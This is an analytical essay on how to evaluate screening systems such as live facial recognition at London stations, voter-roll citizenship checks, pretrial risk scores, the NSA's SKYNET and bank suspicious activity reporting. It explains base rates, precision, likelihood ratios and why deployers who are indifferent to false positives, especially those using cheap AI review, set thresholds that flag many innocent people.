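# Evaluating AI Screening Systems When the Deployer Is Indifferent to False Positives

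## What a screening system does and what counts as a false positive

A screening system examines many people, messages or records and flags some of them for further action. Police run such systems on crowds to find wanted people, election offices run them on voter rolls to find people who have no right to vote, and courts use them to estimate which defendants will offend again. The people a system officially exists to find are its targets, and a flag on anyone else is a false positive.

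The usual argument for testing screening systems assumes that the deployer (the organisation that runs the system and acts on its flags) wants the system to be accurate and will fix or drop it if the results are bad. A deployer that is indifferent to the harm false positives do to the people flagged lacks that reason to act on bad results. Whether a test is still useful then depends largely on what the testers count as an error, and published accuracy figures differ on this more than one might expect.

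### From the crowd to the correction

A trial of live face recognition that began at London Bridge station in February 2026 is a convenient example because British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) describes each step. The population is everyone who walks through a defined zone in front of the camera. The data are the video of their faces and a watchlist of pictures of people whom the police or the courts are looking for, or whom the police suspect of posing a risk. A watchlist typically has several hundred to a few thousand entries. The software turns each face into a template, a numerical description of its features, and scores its similarity to the templates on the list. If a score passes the threshold, the software raises a flag and shows police staff the two pictures.

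The next step is review, in which an operator looks at the flag and an officer on the spot decides whether to approach the person. The consequence may be a few questions, an identity check or an arrest, although the force tells its officers that a flag alone does not justify arrest, search or detention. In the last step, correction, an officer who finds that the software flagged the wrong person reports this to the operator, who keeps a register of true and false flags for each deployment. The software deletes unmatched faces immediately, and the force deletes most of the biometric data behind the flags within 24 hours.

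The deployer chooses the threshold, and lowering it makes the system find more of the people on the list but also flag more people who are not on it. College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for British police, suggests that in most settings fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people who pass by should be falsely flagged. But it lets the official responsible for the system decide what level is acceptable "in light of the force's use case".

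Human review also changes the count of false positives. British Transport Police define one false alert rate for all the software's wrong flags and another for those that remain after an operator discards the flags they judge mistaken. The rate after review can only be the same or lower, so a single published figure is hard to interpret unless readers know whether it was measured before or after review. When the operator discards a flag, no officer asks the person who they are, so the only evidence that the flag was false is the operator's judgment of two pictures.

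### Lists, records and predictions

The station cameras check each passer-by's face against a watchlist. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, distinguishes this one-to-many search from one-to-one verification, in which software compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport. Each extra entry on the list is another chance for a passer-by to resemble someone on it, which is one reason British Transport Police want their watchlists short.

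Other systems check records against each other, with no camera and often no real score. The US Department of Homeland Security runs a collection of databases called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which state officials can use to look for noncitizens on their voter rolls. The Texas Tribune reported that in 2025 the Trump administration made SAVE free for states and let them submit voters' Social Security numbers in batches. By May 2026, SAVE had checked at least 67 million registrations and flagged tens of thousands, according to AP's *Critics fear a midterm purge* (2026).

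The main weakness of a record check is that the records may be out of date. The Social Security Administration's citizenship data, one of SAVE's sources, are often out of date for naturalised citizens. Texas ran its voter roll through SAVE, sent counties lists of flagged voters, and told clerks to demand proof of citizenship and remove anyone who did not reply. The Texas Tribune found at least 87 wrongly flagged voters in 29 counties. All three people flagged in Duval County were citizens. Correcting an error depends on the voter, who has to open the letter, find the papers and send them in.

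A third group of systems predicts conduct from patterns. It includes fraud scores, threat scores and the pretrial tools that courts in the United States apply to more than a million defendants a year. Pollanen (2026) explains in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* that many of these pretrial tools add up points for past convictions, arrests, missed court dates and pending charges. A high enough total earns the label "high risk", which can influence whether a judge keeps the defendant in jail. Unlike a flag based on a face or a citizenship record, a prediction can't be checked against a fact on the day of the flag, and if the judge detains the defendant, nobody will find out what he would have done if released.

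### Counting the outcomes

Every person screened falls into one of four groups. Suppose a screening system examines 10,000 people, of whom 100 are targets (a base rate of 1%).

| | Targets | Non-targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 160 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 9,820 (true negatives) | 9,840 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

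Sensitivity is the share of targets the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets it flags, here 80 out of 9,900, or about 0.8%. Precision, which Pollanen calls positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 160, or 50%.

The 0.8% and the 50% both reflect the same 80 people. A non-target who wants to know how likely the system is to flag them needs the false positive rate. An officer or a judge assessing a flag needs precision, which drops as targets get rarer even if the other two rates stay the same.

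In live use, deployers can rarely fill in the whole table. They see only the flagged cases they follow up, and missed targets (the bottom left cell) go unrecorded. That is why the College of Policing holds that a force can measure sensitivity, which it calls the "true recognition rate", only by putting known people, usually its own officers and staff, on a test watchlist and sending them past the camera. British police also divide false flags by everyone who passes rather than by all non-targets, but this hardly changes the result because so few people in a crowd are targets.

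### What "99% accurate" can mean

Overall accuracy is nearly useless when targets are rare. The system in the table sorts 9,900 of 10,000 people correctly, so its deployer can truthfully call it 99% accurate. A system that never flagged anybody would also be 99% accurate, because it would be right about the 9,900 non-targets and wrong about the 100 targets.

Deployers quote several other quantities under the same name. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, a public summary of a trial that ended in October 2026, reports 1,380,882 scanned faces and 292 flags, 9 of them incorrect. The force divides the 9 errors by all scanned faces to get 0.00065%, which it calls a high level of accuracy. Dividing them by the flags gives 3.1%, so precision was about 97%, which is good. Neither figure shows how many people on the list the system missed.

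Sussex Police in England called their facial recognition system "100 percent" accurate because all 61 of its flags over three months correctly identified someone on a watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That figure is the system's precision, the share of its flags that were correct. It is a strong result, but it doesn't show how many wanted people the cameras missed.

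The London station trial shows that a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against surveillance, reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that by June 2026 the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false flag and no correct ones. The false positive rate was about 0.0003%, better than Western Australia's, but precision was zero. One flag is far too few to judge precision by. Still, a press officer could truthfully describe this system as more than 99.999% accurate. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) put the total by late September at more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, at a cost of £320,000.

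SAVE's official accuracy rate measures how often agency staff verified records correctly in manual reviews. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Homeland Security had lowered its target for the rate from 99% to 97%, and that the actual rate had fallen from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. The newspaper took the change to mean thousands more citizens flagged as noncitizens. That may be right, but it does not follow from the figure, because staff can also mistake noncitizens for citizens, and a citizen can be wrongly flagged when staff accurately report an outdated record.

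An error rate can also mean the result of a laboratory test. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), modern face recognition had an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, depending on conditions, for people who cooperated with the camera. The Federation of American Scientists warns that accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, with surveillance pictures of people who do not cooperate.

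### False relative to what

We can't calculate any of these rates until someone defines the target. If police arrest a released defendant for shoplifting, the "high risk" flag on him was correct if the target is any new arrest, but a false positive if the target is an arrest for a violent felony. According to Pollanen, 20 to 30% of US defendants meet the broad definition before trial and 2 to 5% meet the narrow one. Many published evaluations use the broader outcomes, and Pollanen objects that this makes the tools look more useful for detention decisions than they are for predicting rare violence.

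A deployer can therefore eliminate false positives without changing a single flag, by widening the definition of a true positive. Loose wording can have the same effect. Late in 2025, Harmeet Dhillon, a US Justice Department official, announced that a check of 47.5 million voter records had found "several thousand noncitizens". NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that the department declined to comment when asked whether these were confirmed or potential noncitizens. If everyone SAVE flags counts as a noncitizen, then SAVE has no false positives by definition.

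Some definitions of what a system screens for provide no way to check whether a flag was correct. For example, British Transport Police may put people on a watchlist because they "pose a risk of harm". If such a person passes through the station and causes no harm, the flag may have been wrong, or the risk may have been real but not led to harm that day.

### Three ways to wrong the person flagged

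Most people think of a false positive as the system matching the wrong person. US police arrested Christopher Gatlin for a brutal assault after face recognition software returned him as a possible match for a grainy picture of a hooded figure with a partly hidden face. He had not committed the assault, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, he spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name.

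The system can also match the right person to a listing that should not exist. When SAVE flags a naturalised citizen, it has often matched the right voter to the right file, but the file is out of date. Face recognition has the same problem, but the official statistics don't show it. British Transport Police log a "confirmed true alert" when the person an officer stops is the person in the watchlist picture. They would therefore log one for a man whose warrant a court withdrew last week if his picture was still on the list. A more accurate algorithm would make things worse for him because it would find him more often.

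A flag can be correct while the consequence is unwarranted, and the software's error rates don't measure that. One of the force's examples is a watchlist at St Pancras, the London terminus for trains to the continent, of people under orders not to travel to football matches abroad. Someone on that list may pass through on his way to work. The flag would be correct, and a question or two might be fair, but holding him until kick-off would not be. Or suppose a noncitizen states on a form that she is not a citizen, and a clerk puts her on the voter roll anyway. SAVE would correctly flag her, but a prosecutor would be wrong to charge her with fraud.

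### Who pays

At the London stations, the vendor, the company that makes the system, is NEC. Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial* identifies the software as NEC's NeoFace M40. The British Transport Police are the deployer, and they require their suppliers to submit algorithms for independent testing to a body such as NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory. An auditor in the full sense would examine the working system, including the list and what officers do with the flags. At the stations, the force tests the working system itself, with its own volunteers, and Western Australia's police are also evaluating their trial internally. With SAVE, the deployer's role is split among a federal department that runs the databases, a state that passes on the flags and a county clerk who removes the voter.

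When a system misses a target, the public bears the harm and the deployer may have to explain the failure. A wrongful flag mostly harms the person flagged. A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home because she could not pay her bills. For the deployer, a wrong match takes staff time, and the College of Policing warns that chasing sensitivity may produce too many false flags to manage. When a person is wrongly listed, the deployer may lose nothing, because its records show a correct match.

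False positives can also hurt the deployer if somebody with power penalizes it for them. Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Its staff acted on false matches by confronting customers, throwing some of them out and searching an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

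## Why most flags are wrong when the target is rare

The system in the earlier table was correct for half the people it flagged, but one in every 100 people it screened was a target. Many real targets are much rarer. Suppose a city of a million people contains 100 targets, and a system flags 99% of targets and 1% of everyone else. It finds 99 targets and produces 9,999 false positives among the other 999,900 people. Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, so precision is just under 1%.

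### Bayes' rule and the odds form

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives precision as

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is sensitivity, b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. The top line is the share of the population who are targets and get a flag. The bottom line is the share who get a flag at all. For the city, that is 0.000099 divided by 0.010098, or 0.98%.

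The rule is easier to use in odds. Dividing the share of correct flags by the share of wrong ones leaves

odds that a flag is correct = (s / f) × (b / (1 − b))

The first factor is the likelihood ratio, the probability that the system flags a target divided by the probability that it flags a non-target. The second is the prior odds, the number of targets for each non-target before screening. In the city the likelihood ratio is 99 and the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the odds that a flag is correct are 1 to 101.

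This form separates the system's effect on precision from the population's. The system in the earlier table also had a likelihood ratio of 99, so its flags were equally strong evidence. Precision falls from 50% to 1% only because targets are a hundred times rarer in the city.

People tend to get this wrong because "the system flags 1% of innocent people" sounds like "1% of the people it flags are innocent." The first statement is true here, but about 99% of the people the system flags are innocent. Lawyers call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy.

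### How strong the evidence has to be

Solving the same formula for the likelihood ratio gives the minimum a system needs to reach a given precision. For at least a share p of flags to be correct, the likelihood ratio must be at least p/(1 − p) × (1 − b)/b. Pollanen calls this result the Likelihood Ratio Wall.

| Base rate | Ratio needed for 50% precision | Ratio needed for 75% precision |
|---|---|---|
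| 10% | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 32 | 97 |
| 2% | 49 | 147 |
| 1% | 99 | 297 |

In the city, where the base rate is 0.01%, even 50% precision needs a ratio of 9,999. The table includes a 75% column because US federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is dangerous before a judge can detain him on that ground. Federal judges in an old survey put that standard at about 75%. Pollanen treats such figures as analogies, since no court has set a required precision.

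Actual pretrial tools fall far short. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, is one of the few that anyone can check, because the news organisation ProPublica published scores and outcomes from Broward County, Florida. Among 4,743 defendants, COMPAS flagged as "high risk" for violence 39.6% of those who were later re-arrested for a violent offence and 9.2% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8). In that data set 17.3% of defendants counted as violent reoffenders, so 47% of flags were right. At a base rate of 3%, which is more typical of violent felony arrests before trial, the same ratio would make only 12% of flags right. A judge who detained everyone flagged would then hold eight or nine people to prevent one violent offence.

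That projection assumes that a ratio measured on a broad definition of violence also holds for a narrower and more serious one, which it may not. "Wall" is also a bit strong for a rearrangement of Bayes' rule, as Pollanen more or less acknowledges. The likelihood ratio depends on the threshold, and a deployer can usually increase it by flagging only the most extreme scores, though this lowers sensitivity. For the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted modern pretrial tool, Pollanen estimates that a threshold high enough for 50% precision would flag very few people and miss most of the violent ones.

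A better objection is that the true base rate among all defendants may be higher than the measured one. Researchers measure it on defendants whom judges released, and judges presumably keep the most dangerous ones in jail. A higher base rate would lower the required ratio, but even doubling it from 3% to 6% leaves a required ratio of about 16, and Pollanen finds ratios of only 2 to 6 for current tools.

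### Two ways to miss the problem

Developers often respond to a disappointing tool by recalibrating it. They adjust the scores so that, for example, about 12% of the people given a 12% risk reoffend. This leaves everyone in the same order, so a threshold at the corresponding point on the new scale flags the same people as before, and the sensitivity, the false positive rate and their ratio can't change. Recalibration is still worth doing, because a judge learns more from "12%" than from "high risk". Pollanen wants the reports that go to judges to state that such a flag is correct about one time in nine.

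The other way is to report only the AUC (area under the curve), the usual summary of how well a score ranks people. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen target has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Because the AUC always compares one target with one non-target, it doesn't depend on how many non-targets are in the population. By Pollanen's estimate, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a precision of about 70% where half the people are targets, and about 10% where 3% are.

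Even a very high AUC can mislead. If the city's system had an AUC of 0.99, the average target would still rank below 1% of the non-targets, or about 10,000 people. The AUC is a reasonable first way to compare two tools on one population, but a judge can't use it to determine how far to trust a flag. Validation studies of pretrial tools still tend to report AUC and omit precision. One review of 19 instruments found a median AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending.

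### Heavier policing makes flags weaker

A tool's likelihood ratio also differs between the groups it screens. Where police are more active, people who will never commit a violent offence have more of the arrests and other marks on their records that pretrial tools count, so the tools flag more of them.

Pollanen works through an invented case with ten such marks and two equally violent groups, each with a base rate of 3%. Each mark appears on the records of 15% of non-targets in the lightly policed group and 35% in the heavily policed group. The tool catches 62.4% of targets in both groups, but its false positive rate is 1.1% in the first and 14.8% in the second, so precision falls from 64% to 11%. Moving the threshold can't restore the lost information, because each mark is weaker evidence in the heavily policed group.

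The size of that gap depends on the assumption that targets carry the same number of marks in both groups. If heavily policed targets also have longer records, the tool catches more of them and the gap narrows, from about sixfold to fivefold in one variant. The COMPAS data fit the general pattern. Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and 2.9 times the false positive rate. This doesn't prove that policing caused the difference. Re-arrest also depends on policing, so some flags that would otherwise be false positives may count as "correct" because officers are around to make the arrest.

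### Many small coincidences

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that intuition is a poor guide to whether requiring a lot of evidence before flagging anyone avoids this problem. Suppose a system checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited, payments made and numbers called. Each attribute matches a suspicious pattern by chance for 0.5% of innocent people, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches.

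Matching 15 attributes by coincidence is far more likely than it sounds, because the rule accepts any 15 of the 1,000. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular attributes, chosen beforehand, is about 3 in 10^35. But there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose 15 attributes, and the number of combinations nearly cancels the tiny probability of each one.

An innocent person will have an average of five chance matches (1,000 × 0.005), though some will have eight and a few will have 12. The number of chance matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events. With a mean of five, about one innocent person in 4,400 will have 15 or more matches, which produces about 226 false flags per million innocent people.

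A count of 226 false flags is very good by the standards of the city example. If the system also caught all 100 targets, its precision would be 31%. But Pollanen argues that a system with a fixed threshold must eventually fail as data accumulate, and the decline is steep. With 2,000 attributes and the threshold still at 15, the formula gives about 83,500 false flags per million.

Pollanen also holds that adjusting the threshold cannot prevent failure in the long run, but the formula gives less support for this claim. If the deployer doubles both the data and the threshold, bringing the threshold to 30, false flags fall to about one per four million people. More data can therefore help, provided that real targets match 30 attributes and that the coincidences are independent of each other. The second condition is harder to meet because matches cluster. Someone who lives next to one suspicious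 address will walk past it daily and probably visit others nearby. By Pollanen's rough correction, a year of daily observations that cluster over about a month provides only as much information as six independent ones. Nobody has tested the model on a working surveillance system, since the data are usually secret.

Unequal exposure does even more damage under this kind of rule than in the pretrial example. Suppose a system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 attributes, and it screens two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. If residents of the first match each attribute 0.5% of the time and residents of the second 2%, the first gets about 1,400 false flags and the second about 32,300, which is 23 times as many for four times the exposure.

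### Looking for terrorists in databases

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies funded this kind of search. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined the idea in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) and concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Ordinary people do unusual things all the time, so most unusual patterns are innocent, and the false leads would exhaust the investigators. According to an appendix to the report, the more characteristics an analyst considers together, the more likely any given person is to look odd.

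The committee thought that data-mining software would probably do well at screening airport baggage, where passengers supply plenty of forbidden items to learn from and an inspector can open the bag to check the flag. Terrorists are a harder target because there are few known cases to learn from and they try to hide. The committee also found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the existing programmes.

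Four years later, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) were trying something similar in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces their slides from June 2012. To find couriers for al-Qaeda's leadership, the analysts scored about 55 million phones on how closely they behaved like those of known couriers. At a threshold that missed half the known couriers, the system falsely flagged 0.18% of other phones. After the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", that rate fell to 0.008%.

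Across 55 million phones, the earlier version of SKYNET, with a false positive rate of 0.18%, would produce 99,000 false flags. The better version, at 0.008%, would produce 4,400. The slides don't estimate how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, each version would find 500 of them, and precision would be about 0.5% for the earlier version and 10% for the better one. Their likelihood ratios were 278 and 6,250, which are extraordinarily good by the standards of pretrial tools.

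There is reason to doubt both of SKYNET's reported error rates, because each rests on very few cases. The analysts had seven known couriers' phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes the statistician Patrick Ball, who said the results were worthless if the agency had tested the system on the same records it trained on. The slides indicate that the analysts avoided this by holding back each courier in turn, training on the rest and then trying to find the missing one. But half of seven is only three or four phones, and 0.008% of the 100,000 others in the test is only eight false flags.

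The analysts also found that the agency was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, whereas a random draw of 500 would be expected to include fewer than one. They took this as a sign that they were on the right track. It does suggest that the scores picked up something, but someone can be under surveillance without being a courier. The top-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose reporting often took him to conflict areas. How the agency used the flags is unknown. Some press reports linked the flags to drone strikes, but the slides don't show that anyone was killed because of a score.

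### What raises precision

None of this makes accurate screening impossible. The odds formula has two factors, and a deployer can improve either.

Narrowing the population improves the prior odds if the narrowing uses real evidence. Suppose investigators in the city start from a known target and screen only the 1,000 people in contact with him, of whom ten are targets. The system flags 9.9 targets and 9.9 others on average, so precision rises from 1% to 50% without any change to the software. For this reason, the National Research Council distinguishes subject-based searches, which begin with a suspect, from pattern-based searches, which begin with everybody. However, the narrower search excludes the other 90 targets. Picking 1,000 people at random would not improve precision, because they would have the same base rate as the city on average.

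A second test improves the other factor. If its errors are independent of the first test's, the likelihood ratios multiply. The city example below adds further tests, each as accurate as the first and applied only to people who are still flagged.

| After | Targets still flagged | Non-targets still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Second test | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
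| Third test | 97 | 1 | 99% |

Two extra tests turn a nearly useless flag into a nearly certain one and lose only two more targets, provided the tests' errors are independent. If the second test clears only half of the first test's false positives because it tends to make the same mistakes, about 5,000 innocent people remain and precision is 1.9%. A second algorithm given the same blurred photograph may well repeat the error, and so may a second database that copied its entries from the first. The same condition applies to a human reviewer, who also counts as a second test.

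Some tests are strong enough to use alone, even when the target is rare. Pollanen notes that a standard DNA profile matches an unrelated person about once in 10^12 comparisons, so even if only one person in a million left the trace, a match leaves the odds at about a million to one in favour. In practice, laboratory errors limit the strength of this evidence. If the laboratory swaps samples once in 10,000 cases, the likelihood ratio cannot be much above 10,000. Face recognition can also reach very high likelihood ratios. The Western Australian trial had fewer than seven false flags per million faces, which implies a ratio of about 77,000 even if the cameras detected only half the listed people who walked past.

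Systems that match faces or blood samples establish who somebody is. A person's identity is already settled, and a face or a blood sample carries a great deal of information about it. Whether a defendant will attack someone next spring depends partly on events that have not happened yet, and his arrest record holds little information about those. A police force therefore can't infer from the success of its face matching that a threat score will work equally well.

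### When a wrong flag is cheap

Low precision is sometimes acceptable. At odds of 1 to 101, acting on every flag makes sense if catching one target does more good than 101 wrongful flags do harm. A bank that texts customers about odd card payments may well meet that condition. The National Research Council made the same point about commercial fraud detection, where a call to the customer usually clears up a mistake. Opening a suitcase at an airport takes a few minutes. Six months in jail is a much more serious harm, so Pollanen limits the argument about pretrial tools to decisions of that weight and leaves room for prediction in services that don't take away anyone's liberty.

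The harm from false positives depends largely on what happens after a flag. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes the choice officials face if they screen staff for spies with a test that produces many false positives. They can stall or end the careers of many loyal employees, or they can pay for a slow investigation of everyone who fails. If they choose to investigate, the test only determines who is examined further, so its poor precision costs mostly money.

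### What stronger AI changes

A better model can extract more evidence from the same records. In 2008 the National Research Council observed that most data about terrorists were free text, video and audio, which the software of the time handled poorly. Current AI can interpret the messages and video. It can also apply general knowledge to a case, such as the fact that journalists travel to conflict areas, which a system trained on seven phones could not have learned. Likelihood ratios could rise a lot where the records already contained the evidence.

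But the records limit how well any tool can distinguish future violent offenders from everyone else. Suppose that a particular history of arrests and missed court dates appears in the files of 4% of future violent offenders and 1% of everyone else. If the file is the only information available, a flag on people with that history has a likelihood ratio of four, whether a clerk with a checklist or the best AI model reads it. The National Research Council held that the choice of algorithm generally matters much less than the predictive power of the data. That judgment was about the statistical methods of 2008, and it probably underestimates what AI can now do with a long email archive. It still looks right for a pretrial tool that has only a handful of numbers per defendant.

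The obvious way past the limit is to collect more data about each person. Pollanen opposes this and worries that proof of how weak the current data are will encourage officials to do it. Stronger AI adds to the temptation because it makes it worthwhile to collect material that no analyst would have had time to read.

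## What it means to be indifferent to false positives

Setting a threshold involves a judgement about which mistakes matter. Suppose a system gives someone a probability p of being a target. Flagging that person risks a false positive, and leaving them alone risks a miss. If a false positive costs C_FP and a miss costs C_FN, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and not flagging has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

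p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. A deployer that gives no weight to false positives has a C_FP of zero, so its threshold is also zero and it should flag everyone with any chance of being a target.

### What the deployer pays for

Real deployers don't go that far, because flags cost them money. Somebody has to read each one, make a phone call or drive to an address. Let k be what the deployer spends on handling a flag, and V what it gains from finding a target. A deployer that looks only at its own costs and gains flags people when

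p > k / V

The harm to the person flagged does not enter into this. A deployer that does count it, at an amount h for each false positive, has the threshold

p > (k + h) / (V + h)

Indifference means that h is zero. If wrongful flags began to get people fired, when before they had taken up an afternoon, and the deployer's own expenses stayed the same, an indifferent deployer would not change its threshold.

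Cheap AI also lowers the indifferent deployer's threshold by a much larger factor than it does for a deployer that counts the harm from false positives. Suppose a found target is worth $10,000 and a human analyst costs $100 per flag. The indifferent deployer's threshold is 1%. If an AI model can do the analyst's work for $1, the threshold drops to 0.01%. A deployer that counts $1,000 of harm per false positive starts at 10% and drops only to 9.1%, because most of its expected cost per flag comes from that harm rather than the analyst's time.

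In the city of a million people with 100 targets, the scores might fall into four bands.

| Score | People | Targets among them | Chance of being a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| High | 1,500 | 30 | 2% |
| Middle | 50,000 | 20 | 0.04% |
| Low | 948,300 | 10 | 0.001% |

With human analysts, the indifferent deployer flags the top two bands, which contain 70 targets and 1,630 other people. With AI review, it also flags the middle band, which contains 20 more targets and 49,980 more innocent people. The extra reviews cost $50,000 and the extra targets are worth $200,000, so the deployer gains $150,000 by its own accounting. At $1,000 of harm each, the new false positives do about $50 million of harm. A deployer that counts this harm flags only the top band, with or without AI.

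Cheap review could also help the people flagged, if the AI clears most of them before anyone contacts them. An indifferent deployer has much more reason to pay for this review when the next step is expensive, such as an arrest, than when it is a form letter. A law that made the deployer compensate people for wrongful flags would make k include some of the harm.

A high threshold is weak evidence that a deployer cares about false positives. An agency may flag only the highest scores because its staff can follow up only 200 flags a week, and it may lower the threshold as soon as they can handle more.

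### Ignorance, tolerance and appetite

A deployer may care a great deal about its error rate without knowing what it is. A police chief who believes a vendor's claim of 99% accuracy might raise the threshold after seeing the results of a proper test. The usual argument for testing applies well to her, but less well to a chief who could have ordered the test cheaply and chose not to.

Other deployers know that most of their flags are wrong and accept it because each mistake does little harm, as with an airport metal detector. Medical screening is a harder case because a false alarm can lead to weeks of worry and an unnecessary biopsy. But the patient also benefits if the test finds a disease early, can usually decline the test, and has a doctor who is supposed to weigh those harms.

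Some deployers want false positives. If a wrongful flag is worth an amount w to the deployer, the deployer gains by flagging someone when p × V + (1 − p) × w > k. When both V and w are larger than k, this is true for every value of p, so the deployer gains by flagging anyone, whatever their score. The gain can be money, as when an agency collects repayments from people it has wrongly found to have committed fraud, or progress towards a quota. An officer who wants to search a car benefits from a drug dog's alert whether or not the car contains drugs, and a government that rules by fear may benefit from arresting people who have done nothing.

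Deployers with these different attitudes would respond differently to a free upgrade that halves false positives and misses no additional targets. The indifferent deployer would accept it because each false positive costs k to handle, but would pay no more than k to avoid one. A deployer that profits from false positives would decline the upgrade.

### How honest banks come to cry wolf

An organisation can act as if it were indifferent to false positives, even when its staff care about them, because the law punishes only missed cases. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer of laundering money. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, which passes them to investigators. The government fines banks for failing to report suspicious transactions but not for reporting innocent customers. Takáts (2006),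 in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built the first formal model of how these one-sided fines affect the reports.

In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is laundering. It then decides whether to file a report, at a cost c. The government investigates, putting more effort into transactions that look more suspicious. If it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it imposes a fine F. When the government has a chance I of uncovering unreported laundering, the bank files if p × I × F > c, or

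p > c / (I × F)

This is the indifferent deployer's k/V, with an avoided fine in place of a found target. Doubling the fine halves the threshold.

Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering and that a bank's monitoring produces a warning for 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Then 8.3% of transactions with a warning are laundering, compared with 0.11% of those without one. Suppose also that filing a report costs $100, monitoring a transaction costs $20, and the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering. Under Takáts's formulas, a fine of less than about $340,000 per missed case is too low to make the bank monitor reliably. A fine above $8.9 million makes the bank report every transaction, because even a 0.11% chance of laundering is too risky to leave unreported.

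The government learns no more when the bank reports every transaction than when it reports none. With these numbers, the government prosecutes 67% of laundering when the bank reports only the transactions with warnings, and 9% when it reports every transaction or none. Part of the drop occurs because investigating without informative reports is less worthwhile, so the government does less of it. The result is all-or-nothing because there are only two signals, and a real bank would dilute its reports more gradually.

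Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, which would make the bank pay for its false positives. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole. The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will already be investigating harder, which makes the same fine more threatening.

The fee becomes more important as reports get cheaper to write. If AI cuts the filing cost to $1 and monitoring still costs $20, the bank starts reporting everything at a fine of about $89,000 but won't monitor unless the fine is at least about $220,000, so no fine produces useful reports. If AI makes monitoring a hundred times cheaper too, fines between about $3,400 and $89,000 work, but all the fines that worked before are now too high.

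The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts found that American fines and reports both rose steeply in the years up to 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. This fits the model, but so much changed in American law enforcement after September 2001 that the fall could have other causes. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after being inspected, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. Italian banks may have been under less pressure, at a point where more pressure still helps. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), also on Italy, showed in theory that a system with fewer errors can also deter less laundering, so a regulator may have to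 choose between reducing errors and deterring laundering.

Takáts's measure of social welfare counts laundering, investigation costs and the bank's expenses, but not harm to innocent customers. His only argument against excess reports is that they waste information, so it should persuade even a government that is indifferent to the people reported.

### Bank reporting in 2026

American financial institutions filed more than 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, a record and 8% more than in 2024 (Forvis Mazars, *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025*, 2026). Jim Richards, who used to run anti-money-laundering compliance at Wells Fargo, told Butler (*More SARs, not better ones*, 2026), "You're not going to get in trouble from filing too much." He expects AI agents that screen cases and write the reports to increase the number of reports, but not necessarily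 their quality.

Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, searched the bank data in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025 (IRS, 2026). That is good evidence that the database is useful, but it doesn't show how many of the four million reports helped anyone. "If everything is important, then nothing is important," one of the agency's investigators complained in Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*.

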